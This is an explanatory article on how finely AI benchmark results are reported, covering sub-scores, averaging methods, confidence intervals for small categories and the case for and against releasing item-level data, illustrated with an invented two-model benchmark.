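# Sub-scores in AI benchmarks: how finely results are reported and what conclusions the parts support

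## What is a sub-score, and how finely can a result be reported?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run a model on it and usually publish one number, such as the percentage of correct answers. Each question or task is called an item, each attempt by a model at an item is a run, and the score over all the items is the total score. A sub-score is the score over only some of the items, such as the chemistry questions or the hardest tenth.

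A total can hide large differences between its parts. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. When researchers broke the result down by group, they found errors on 34.5% of women with darker skin and on 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The total also depended on whose faces were in the test, and the same system would have scored much higher on light-skinned faces alone.

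### One set of results at six levels

The granularity of a result is the finest level of detail its publisher makes available. This section compares the levels using an invented benchmark with 200 items in five categories of unequal size. Two models, A and B, each attempt every item three times, which makes 600 runs per model. The percentages are the share of runs that succeeded.

| Category | Items | Model A | Model B |
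|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80 | 85% | 75% |
| Reading | 60 | 80% | 70% |
| Coding | 30 | 60% | 70% |
| Law | 20 | 50% | 65% |
| Laboratory safety | 10 | 40% | 60% |
| Total | 200 | 74% | 71% |

The coarsest level is the composite, one number that combines several benchmarks or sub-scores. Suppose a leaderboard averages this total with the score on a second benchmark, where Model A gets 60% and Model B 63%. Both models then have a composite of 67, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell that their scores differ. A composite also depends on how items are divided into benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds its scale from benchmark averages because item outcomes are missing for many benchmarks. It notes that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would effectively double its weight, even with the same answers.

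The totals, 74% for Model A and 71% for Model B, show the difference again but not which categories it comes from. Model A's lead comes entirely from arithmetic and reading, and Model B is ahead in the other three categories. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which sorts test items by subject, skill and cultural specificity, reports that 29.5% of pairs of real models reverse their order between science and art and sports. Some of those reversals will be due to chance among closely matched models, so the figure is better evidence that totals hide differences between categories than of how often those differences are real.

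Category scores, in turn, don't show which items a model solved. Model A could reach 50% on law by solving every contract question and no criminal one, or by solving half of each. After an update, it could gain five items and lose five others without changing its category score. An item table keeps this information by recording each model's outcome on each item, with one row per item and one column per model. Readers can get all three levels of detail for MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) reports each model's total score, its accuracy in each subject, and every raw prompt and prediction. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* shows such a table for 71 models and 13,868 questions, with a 1 or a 0 in every cell.

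Item-level data gives each model's outcome on each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) asks for releases to include the item's text, the test conditions, the model's response and the scores, not just whether each answer was right. The paper points out that evaluators produce all of this whenever they run a benchmark, but routinely throw it away once they have the totals.

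The run table is one level more detailed than the item table. This one shows the ten laboratory-safety items from the invented benchmark, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Item | Model A, runs 1–3 | Model A, item score | Model B, runs 1–3 | Model B, item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 191 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 192 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 |
| 193 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
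| 194 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 |
| 195 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 |
| 196 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| 197 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 |
| 198 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 199 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 |
| 200 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |

Model A solves four items every time and never solves the other six, while Model B solves two every time and is erratic on the rest. The item scores here still show this because they are averages of three runs, but many evaluators condense the runs further. LM Evaluation Harness, a common program for running benchmarks, uses the first run and ignores the others by default, according to its manual, *Scoring and Metrics*. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, averages the runs unless the user picks another rule. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists several, including the chance of at least one success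 in k attempts and the chance that all k attempts succeed. The choice of rule can change which model is ahead. On laboratory safety, Model A gets 40% under every one of these rules, while Model B gets 50% from first runs alone, 60% from the mean, 100% if one success in three is enough, and 20% if all three must succeed.

Consistency also varies between kinds of item. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent from one attempt at a question to the next, but the questions differed more from one another, and neither difference shows in the averages.

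The finest level exists only where the marker uses a rubric, a list of separate criteria for one answer. Say that a laboratory-safety answer succeeds only if it meets four criteria. Model A's three failures on item 193 might then look like this:

| Criterion | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the hazard | met | met | met |
| Names the right protective equipment | met | met | met |
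| Gives the steps in a safe order | not met | not met | not met |
| Explains how to dispose of the waste | met | not met | met |

The run table has three zeros for this. A developer who sees the result for each criterion learns that every answer named the hazard and the right equipment but put the steps in the wrong order.

### Averaging over items or over categories

The totals of 74% and 71% are averages over items, so each category counts in proportion to its size. This method is called micro-averaging. The other common method, macro-averaging, averages the category scores with equal weight. It gives Model A (85 + 80 + 60 + 50 + 40) / 5 = 63% and Model B (75 + 70 + 70 + 65 + 60) / 5 = 68%. On the same runs, Model A leads by three points under micro-averaging but trails by five under macro-averaging.

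The reason is that Model A is stronger in the large categories. Arithmetic and reading make up 70% of the items, so a ten-point lead on both adds seven points to Model A's lead in the item average, and Model B's leads in the other subjects offset only four of them. In the category average, arithmetic and reading have only 40% of the weight, and one laboratory-safety item counts eight times as much as one arithmetic item.

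Evaluation software sets default weights for combining sub-scores, and users may not notice them. LM Evaluation Harness weights by size unless the user switches that off, according to its *Groups & Benchmarks*. MMLU follows the same practice, so a subject with 200 questions has four times the influence of a subject with 50. Inspect also pools all the items by default when it reports an overall figure next to the category scores. Equal weights are no more neutral. Burnell and colleagues observe that in BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, a plain average over tasks counts sports understanding as much as causal reasoning. Sometimes, though, there is a good argument for equal weights. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of genetic sequences, averages over its 13 categories because two of them, with 30 and 22 of the 100 tasks, would otherwise dominate.

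In three recent benchmarks that computed both averages, the choice between them mattered less than the invented example suggests. Across 40 models in *GENEB*, the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.988, where 1 would mean identical orderings. *TasteBench* (2026), which tests predictions about food and has only 5 to 18 products per category, got 0.881 and the same best model. In *DashArena* (2026), which compares eight models at building data dashboards, weighting topics equally swapped two models whose results overlapped. Two models can change places only if the categories differ in size and one model tends to do better in the larger categories while the other does better in the smaller ones. This is mainly a risk for models with close scores, so a reader comparing them would want both averages. Category scores with item counts are more useful still, because a hospital or a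 law firm can then weight the categories to match its own work.

### Standard error and confidence interval

Any of these scores can be used to measure two different things. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, performance on the exact items in the set, from generalized accuracy, performance across the wider population of similar items. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people want to know generalized accuracy, because they care about a set of thirty coding puzzles, for example, only as a guide to similar coding tasks.

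Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from an unlimited pool that nobody sees. The score a model would get on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind is its true score, or for a category its true sub-score. A different draw of thirty items would have been a little easier or harder for the model, and the measured score would have moved. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one that comes from having few items. For items marked right or wrong, with one run each, it is

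√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured share of correct answers and n is the number of items.

Take a single run through the coding category in which Model B solves 21 of the 30 items. Then p is 0.7, p(1 − p) is 0.21, and 0.21 divided by 30 is 0.007. The square root of that is 0.084, so the standard error is 8.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 54% to 86%. The 95% is a property of the method: if someone drew thirty fresh items again and again and built the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true sub-score. (With very few items, or scores close to 0 or 100%, this recipe becomes unreliable and statisticians prefer other intervals.)

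The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items. The same 70% would have a standard error of 3.2 points on 200 items and 14.5 points on ten. Even a whole benchmark can be small enough to have a sizeable error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a model that solves half of HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 programming problems. Some error remains even if a model always gives the same answer to a given question, because the score still depends on which questions the examiner picked. In another of Wang's examples, two deterministic models get 50 and 52 questions right out of 100, and the second still can't reliably be called better.

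Miller warns against counting repeated runs as extra items, because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the pool. Three runs on 30 coding items give 90 outcomes, but putting n = 90 into the formula would wrongly shrink the standard error from 8.4 points to 4.8. The sound procedure is to average the runs for each item first and then compute the standard error from the spread of the 30 item scores. Extra runs still help by averaging out the luck of individual answers, but only up to a limit. In a case that Miller works through, with item difficulty spread evenly from hopeless to certain, three runs cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by four ninths under his formula. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, and reducing the rest requires more items.

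### Six claims that people draw from a sub-score

Even when a publisher reports category scores with standard errors, readers may interpret them in different ways. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, follows a tradition in educational testing that judges whether a particular interpretation of a score is valid, not whether the test itself is. The same result may be good evidence of performance on more items from the same template but poor evidence of performance in open-ended professional work. Six interpretations of a sub-score are common, and each needs different evidence.

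1. A success rate on this kind of item: Model B gets about 60% of laboratory-safety questions right. The evidence is a set of items that represents the kind, and enough of them.
2. One model beats another here: Model B is better than Model A at law. This is a claim about a difference, and the natural evidence is how both models did on each of the same items.
3. A model is weaker here than there: Model A is worse at laboratory safety than at arithmetic. The laboratory items may simply be harder for everyone, so the evidence has to separate a weak model from a hard category.
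4. Training improved this: the new version of Model A is better at coding. That calls for results from before and after under the same conditions, and for some way to rule out other causes, such as test items that leaked into the training data.
5. This is a separate ability: laboratory safety is a skill of its own, distinct from whatever the total measures. Two models cannot settle that. It takes results from many, and a test of whether the sub-score has added value, meaning that it predicts its own true value better than the total does.
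6. The model never does this: Model B gave no dangerous advice in thirty runs. Here the evidence has to bear on behaviour too rare to appear in thirty runs, and on requests that the benchmark does not contain.

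## How finely do published benchmarks report?

Most benchmark papers give at least one sub-score. For Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. One question on the reviewers' form was whether a paper gave scores for any specific subset of its task, such as the harder items. The reviewers recorded 363 yeses and 91 noes, which is 80% yes. (The two counts add up to 454, slightly more than the number of papers, so the share is approximate.)

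A yes doesn't mean the sub-score is good, because a single subset of any size was enough. The count also covers only each benchmark's original paper, not the results that developers later publish on it. The reviewers had to make judgement calls, too. When a second reviewer went through 46 of the papers, agreement on the form's categorical questions averaged 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

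Sub-scores matter most when a benchmark is designed to measure several things, as 61.2% of those reviewed were. For example, a test of AI agents may require a model to work out what the user wants and to write its output in a fixed structure. The reviewers found that 261 papers with such benchmarks measured the parts separately and 46 did not.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, far fewer than had sub-scores. Even if all of those papers also had sub-scores, about four in five of the papers with sub-scores would have had no such statistics.

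The review covers papers from six large conferences between 2018 and 2024, with very few papers from the first two years. Bean and colleagues point out that it misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it is a better guide to academic practice than to the tests developers quote when they launch a model.

### Seven benchmarks compared

The table compares seven well-known benchmarks and indexes by the detail available to someone who wants more than a total.

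| Benchmark | What it tests | Detail available |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability, combined from many benchmarks | One number per model |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 2,500 items in 8 domains |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | About 12,000 items in 14 subjects |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Calling software functions correctly | 20 categories |
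| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | About 300 problems in 23 categories (early 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Results for each of 500 items, at 4 difficulty levels |
| HealthBench | Conversations about health | Separate criteria for each of 5,000 conversations |

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, reports the coarsest results. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which takes benchmark averages as its input, so nobody can trace a model's index value back to particular items.

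The number of categories in a benchmark is a poor guide to how informative each category's score is. MMLU-Pro has more than 800 items per subject on average, while FrontierMath had about 13 per category in early 2025, and some categories had fewer than three. With two items, the only possible scores from a single run are 0%, 50% and 100%.

SWE-bench Verified has only four difficulty levels, but readers can use its per-item results to make their own categories. Someone who maintains a web framework could select the bugs from similar software and compare models on those alone.

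HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores answers on individual rubric criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, and a grading model checks the answer against every one. This allows two kinds of sub-score. One groups whole conversations by theme, such as emergencies. The other groups criteria by type across all conversations, so a developer can see whether a model loses more points for inaccurate statements or for leaving things out.

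### Category sizes in Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, which its publishers group into eight domains. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) gives each domain's share of the questions. The item counts below are calculated from those rounded shares, so they are approximate.

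| Domain | Share | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 1,025 |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 275 |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 250 |
| Physics | 9% | 225 |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 225 |
| Other | 9% | 225 |
| Chemistry | 7% | 175 |
| Engineering | 4% | 100 |

Because the total is an average over items, a ten-point improvement in mathematics raises it by about four points, while the same improvement in engineering raises it by less than half a point.

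Scale Labs' public leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models by total score and gives a 95% confidence interval for each. The best model scores 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so the next five models, with scores from 44.3% to 46.5%, share second place. Even with 2,500 questions, the test can't separate these five. The interval for a score on the roughly 100 engineering questions would be about five times as wide.

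Researchers who use only part of the benchmark have even fewer items. Sharma and colleagues, who doubt that the eight domains measure separate abilities, tested 29 models on the 513 multiple-choice questions without images. Removing the 85 questions that no model solved left 428, and only four of the eight domains had at least 50 of these.

The questions also change over time. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety built the test together, starting with 2,700 public questions. They removed faulty questions and ones that models could answer by searching the web, replaced some of them from a reserve, and settled on 2,500 in April 2025. In September 2026 the Center released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected edition in which harder questions replace some of the easy ones. Chemistry scores from the fixed and rolling editions therefore come from different sets of questions,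 and a lower score on the rolling edition may only mean that its questions are harder.

### Tracing a score to its source

Published scores often come with too little information for readers to tell which items they cover. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The paper traces this figure to the website Artificial Analysis, which reported it as the model's accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of MATH-500, a particular version of the benchmark. Another source could publish a different number for GPT-5 on MATH, and both could be correct.

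Their remedy is to file every result under five levels: the family of related benchmarks, the composite (if there is one), the benchmark, the split (a category such as algebra) and the metric (the scoring rule). This makes it clear which sub-score a number is, but the breakdown stops at categories and doesn't cover individual items.

Reuel and colleagues applied the scheme to about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no other result to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but readers will often be unable to find out, because in 96.5% of cases the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

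### The case for publishing every outcome

Publishers choose the categories, so a reader who needs different ones has to start from the outcome on each item. Burnell and colleagues argued this in *Science* in April 2023, and later proposals build on it. The *Science* article cited a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. This is compatible with the 80% that Bean and colleagues found for sub-scores, because a paper can publish category averages without publishing the item outcomes behind them.

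Some of their examples involve errors that no one would have thought to make a category for. One image classifier was excellent at telling ships from horses, but it relied on the background and on watermarks that named the picture's source. In breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. Those missed cases are a reason to use both the system and radiologists, but a hospital that knew only the overall result might replace its radiologists.

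Burnell and colleagues recommend four practices:

- Break results down by the features of a task that affect performance, and explain how any averages were made.
- Design benchmarks so that these features vary systematically, and label every item with them.
- Publish every system's recorded result on every item, including response times and partial or full traces where they exist.
- Publish the information about each item that other researchers need for their own analyses.

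They also warn that breaking results down leaves fewer items in each group, so a striking pattern may be due to chance. They advise using many varied items, choosing the features before looking at the results where possible, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

Few researchers publish these outcomes, even though they already exist, and Burnell and colleagues blame incentives. Cleaning and documenting the data is work that earns little credit, and some researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a discovery first. Burnell and colleagues suggest that funders and journals require the data, and that each set of results get an identifier so that others can cite it.

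### What item-level data has revealed

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* renewed the argument in 2026 and came with OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Each record keeps the original item separate from the prompt the model received, because evaluators can present the same question in different ways.

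OpenEval used the data to look for bad items. For each item, it calculated the correlation between models' results on that item and their scores on the rest of the benchmark. Strong models should solve a good item more often than weak ones, so the correlation should be high. It was 0.84 for one MMLU question, but close to zero or negative for others, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these questions. An item like that may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording, or it may test something the other items don't. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so someone has to read the question.

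This method assumes that the models give somewhat independent evidence, which is doubtful when many of them share training data or descend from one another. The team checked part of this problem on 1,000 MMLU-Pro items by leaving out each developer's models in turn. The correlations barely changed, so they did not depend on any single developer's models, but this check would not detect a weakness common to all developers.

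A second analysis used statistical clustering to group the simple reasoning puzzles in task 15 of the bAbI benchmark by which models tended to solve them. In a typical puzzle, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. The groups matched the answers almost perfectly. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, nearly all the "wolf" puzzles into another, and the "mouse" and "cat" puzzles into a third. The answer should have made little difference if the task measured only deduction, so some models probably tended to name certain animals regardless of the puzzle. A total score could not have revealed this, and category scores could have done so only if someone had thought to sort the puzzles by answer.

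Item outcomes also help explain why two scores disagree. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's public evaluation project, and compared the results with the official ones item by item. In one benchmark, the two runs had used different examples from the same source, so their scores weren't comparable. In another, the model Pythia had an official score of zero, which on its own would have looked like a lack of ability. But its recorded answers in the official run were blank, while in the rerun it gave real answers and got some of them right.

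### Reasons to keep items private

The most common reason to withhold items is leakage. Questions posted on the web can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall the answers. Humanity's Last Exam keeps some questions private for this reason. Its makers want to compare scores on the public and private sets periodically to see whether models have overfitted to the public one. But Scale Labs does not currently report scores on the private set, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

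OpenEval replies that secrecy also makes leakage harder to deal with. A developer who has the full text of a benchmark can search for it in the training data and remove it, and outsiders who have models' answers can check them for signs of memorisation. This is a good answer to accidental leakage, but a weaker one where a developer has an incentive to train on the test. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, adds that developers can use released items to generate similar questions and train on those, which removing exact copies from the training data does not prevent. The network concludes that evaluators can reduce the risk substantially only by keeping back a large part of the test, though how much is still under debate.

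The risk a release adds depends on the benchmark. If the questions and answers are already public, a table of which model got which item right reveals hardly anything new. Full responses are riskier because a correct response to a hard problem is a worked solution that a developer could train on.

Other items are dangerous in themselves. A test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon may need detailed questions and correct answers, and a test of safeguards may contain prompts that get around them. For hazardous datasets, the AAIMES Network recommends publishing a description of the set, how the evaluators built and checked it, and possibly some invented examples. Evaluators can share the real items with vetted recipients who need them.

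Privacy and licences also restrict some releases. To share the data, evaluators have to convert, check and upload the files, and somebody has to pay for storage and corrections. If evaluators don't share the data, other groups must repeat the tests. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* gives an estimate of up to $370,000 for reproducing the results in one public collection, without counting agents, reasoning models or repeated runs.

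### Options between secrecy and full release

An evaluator can publish the outcome on each item without the item's text. In the invented benchmark from the previous section, this would mean releasing the table for laboratory-safety items 191 to 200 and keeping the questions secret. Readers could see that Model A never solves six of the items, compute a standard error, and compare the two models on each question. With labels for topic and difficulty, they could also group the items into new categories. But they couldn't check whether the answer key is wrong for item 193, or discover a pattern that the labels don't cover, such as the one in the bAbI puzzles.

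Publishing outcomes and labels without the questions is often a good compromise when the concern is leakage, because most statistical uses of item-level data need nothing more. It is less suitable for dangerous subjects. A table showing that a model reliably solves one labelled step in making a pathogen could help an attacker choose a model, even with the question hidden. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to consider what people could infer from a release as well as what it states.

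The OpenEval proposal lists three other arrangements:

- Evaluators release some items and reserve the rest for later tests. A gap between the two scores can then indicate leakage, as long as the two sets are similar in content and difficulty.
- Researchers register and accept terms of use before they get access.
- Evaluators publish the items after a fixed delay, such as one round of evaluation.

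According to the proposal itself, nobody has yet established how well such safeguards work in practice. The delay, for instance, protects a test only while its questions are secret, so a benchmark that uses the delay needs a steady supply of new questions.

### A common format for results

Even when evaluators publish item outcomes, their files often use incompatible formats. Batzner and colleagues counted 31 formats in the results they collected. Their project, Every Eval Ever, provides a shared format and a public database. The project began in February 2026, according to *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* by the EvalEval Coalition, the group of institutions that runs it.

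Each record covers one evaluation run. It includes who produced the result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores with their metrics. It also includes whether a higher score is better, because 0.31 would be good on some measures of toxic language but poor on a coding test.

Item-level data goes in a separate, optional file with one line per item. Each line can hold the prompt, the response, the reference answer and the score, and for agents also the whole sequence of messages and tool calls. Converters produce these files automatically from the logs of three common evaluation programs, HELM, LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect, if the logs contain item outcomes. Many contributions come from papers and leaderboards that never published item outcomes, so the database can hold only their reported scores.

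By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. The format accepts incomplete records, so the collection also shows what evaluators leave out. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 formats equally, only 30% of results included the number of samples behind a score's uncertainty. Without that number, a reader can't work out a standard error for a total or a sub-score. The service or software that ran the model was recorded in 27% of results under the same weighting, but in only 2% when every result counted equally. The second figure is much lower because the formats that record this information contribute relatively few results.

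Missing details like these can lead readers to compare numbers that aren't comparable. Two published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7% and 48.8%, differ because of the evaluation software. The Every Eval Ever database keeps both results and records the conditions behind each, so readers can see why they differ. It doesn't run tests and can't supply a setting that the original evaluator didn't record.

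### Guidance from the AI institutes

Under the AAIMES Network's 2026 guidance, companies, governments and independent evaluators should share as much as possible by default. At a minimum, they should report the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Under the guidance, almost all evaluations also need confidence intervals.

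Most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed would not meet that standard. But the guidance calls for less detail than Burnell and colleagues do. It does not recommend publishing category scores or the outcome on each item, so an evaluator could follow it by reporting a single total, an interval and a good description of the test.

It does distinguish between audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results without learning how to misuse a model. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive information under controls, and developers may need the detailed findings so that they can fix the weaknesses an evaluator discovered. The same evaluation can therefore have a coarse public report and a much finer private one.

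Batzner and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires reproducible risk assessments, and they argue that current reporting isn't standardised enough to make them possible.

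## How uncertain is a score based on few items?

If a model gets 80% of the items in a category right, the number of items mostly determines how far its true sub-score may be from 80%. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for four item counts, using the Wilson formula explained below.

| Items | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% |
| 30 | 24 | 63–90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
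| 1,000 | 800 | 77–82% |

A score of 80% on ten items is consistent with a model that fails half of all such questions, and also with one that fails about one in seventeen. Measuring an 80% score to within five points either way takes about 250 items, far more than a typical FrontierMath category has. A small category's score is no more precise for being part of a large benchmark. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that sub-tasks differ, so each needs an interval based on its own number of items.

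### Three ways to calculate an interval

The normal interval is the one from the first section, 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For eight correct answers out of ten, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 0.126, and the interval runs from 55% to an impossible 105%. The formula gives this upper limit because it uses the same standard error in both directions, but the actual standard error depends on the model's true score. It is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the true score approaches 0% or 100%.

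The Wilson interval corrects this by giving each possible true score its own standard error. A model with a true score of 50% has a standard error of 15.8 points on ten items. The observed 80% is 30 points away, or 1.9 standard errors, so 50% stays inside the interval. A model with a true score of 95% has a standard error of only 6.9 points, which puts 80% about 2.2 standard errors away, so 95% falls outside. Solving for the two scores that are exactly z = 1.96 standard errors away gives

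(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 10, this becomes (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 49% to 94%. The interval's midpoint is 72%, below the observed 80%, because there is more room for error on the lower side.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, an assumption about the true score before the test, and updates it with the results. If every true score from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, then after s correct and f wrong answers the possible true scores follow a bell-like curve known as the Beta distribution:

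Beta(1 + s, 1 + f)

Eight correct and two wrong answers give Beta(9, 3). Its average is 9/12, or 75%, and the middle 95% of the curve runs from 48% to 94%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true score lies in this particular range, a conclusion that a confidence interval does not support.

### How often the intervals contain the true score

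Checking an interval method requires cases where the true score is known, so Bowyer and colleagues simulated them. They picked 100 true scores at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true score.

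Normal intervals contained the true score too rarely. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained it in only 92.5% of cases. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained it too rarely. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the intended 95% at all four sizes. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary.

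Scores near 0 or 100% cause much of the trouble. When every answer is right, p(1 − p) is zero, and the normal interval shrinks to the single value 100%. The bootstrap interval does the same, because every resample of a perfect result is also perfect. A model with a true score of 95% on a category of ten items gets all ten right in about 60% of tests, and the normal interval misses the true score in those tests, so its coverage is only 40%. The Wilson interval's coverage is 91%, still below the nominal 95%, because it is about right on average over many possible true scores but not at each one.

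Bowyer and colleagues found the same faults in real results. In a 20-question tool-use test from the company LangChain, AI agents spell out strings of letters by calling a separate tool for each letter. Some models' normal intervals on this test had no width, and others extended beyond the possible range of scores. Both faults also appeared in results on 15 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

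They recommend Wilson or Beta intervals for a single model's score, however many items the benchmark has. They don't give a size at which the normal interval becomes safe, because that depends on the case. Each recommended interval takes a line or two of code with a standard Python library, and neither does worse than the normal interval on large benchmarks.

The recommendation assumes that each item is marked either right or wrong and that the items are independent draws from the same population. The simulated true scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which matches the Beta method's prior and so gives it an advantage. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true scores from a narrower range, the Beta intervals were too wide for small sets, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of items grew.

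Miller, whose recommendations they criticise, uses the normal interval but assumes a large number of questions, so the two positions are closer than they look. For 80 correct answers out of 100, the normal interval is 72–88% and the Wilson interval is 71–87%, a difference that would affect few decisions. The choice of interval matters for categories with a few dozen items or fewer, and for larger ones where a model gets nearly everything right or wrong.

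### What a score of zero rules out

A model that never does something in a test may still do it fairly often. Suppose an evaluator watches for one kind of failure in ten independent trials and sees none. If the true failure rate were 26%, the chance of ten clean trials in a row would be 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 5%. A higher rate would make the result less likely still, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. For n trials without a failure, the bound is

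1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For about 30 or more trials, 3 divided by n is a good approximation of the bound. The bound is one-sided because only high rates are of interest here. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval splits its 5% evenly between the two sides, so its upper limit for ten trials is 31%. The one-sided bound also applies to perfect scores, so ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true score as low as 74%.

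The bound assumes that the trials are independent. In the invented benchmark from the first section, Model B gave no dangerous advice in thirty runs on laboratory safety, which suggests a bound of 9.5%. But those were three runs on each of ten items. If the model tends to give the same kind of answer to the same question, the bound is closer to 26%.

### More runs or more items?

A score depends both on the choice of items and on the luck of each run. Miller separates the two in a formula for the variance of the score:

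(variance between items + variance between runs / K) / n

Here n is the number of items and K is the number of runs per item. The variance between items measures how much the model's chance of success varies across items. More runs reduce only the second term, but more items reduce both.

In the example from the first section, where the probability of success on an item ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between items is 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. These values give the following standard errors.

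| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 items, 1 run each | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 items, 3 runs each | 90 | 6.8 points |
| 30 items, 10 runs each | 300 | 5.8 points |
| 30 items, unlimited runs | unlimited | 5.3 points |
| 90 items, 1 run each | 90 | 5.3 points |
| 300 items, 1 run each | 300 | 2.9 points |

A score from 90 items run once each is as precise as a score from 30 items with unlimited runs. Running 300 items once each gives half the standard error of running 30 items ten times each, though both take 300 runs. An evaluator with more items available should therefore use them before repeating any. Repeating makes sense when items are scarce, as they usually are in a small category, because a run costs less than writing and checking a new question.

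How much further runs help depends on the model. In the invented benchmark, Model A was perfectly consistent on laboratory safety, so further runs would add almost nothing. Model B was erratic on most of those items, so further runs would make its score noticeably more stable.

For some multiple-choice tests, evaluators can eliminate random variation between runs. If the model answers without reasoning first, they can use the probability it assigns to the correct option as the item score, which is as precise as averaging over unlimited runs.

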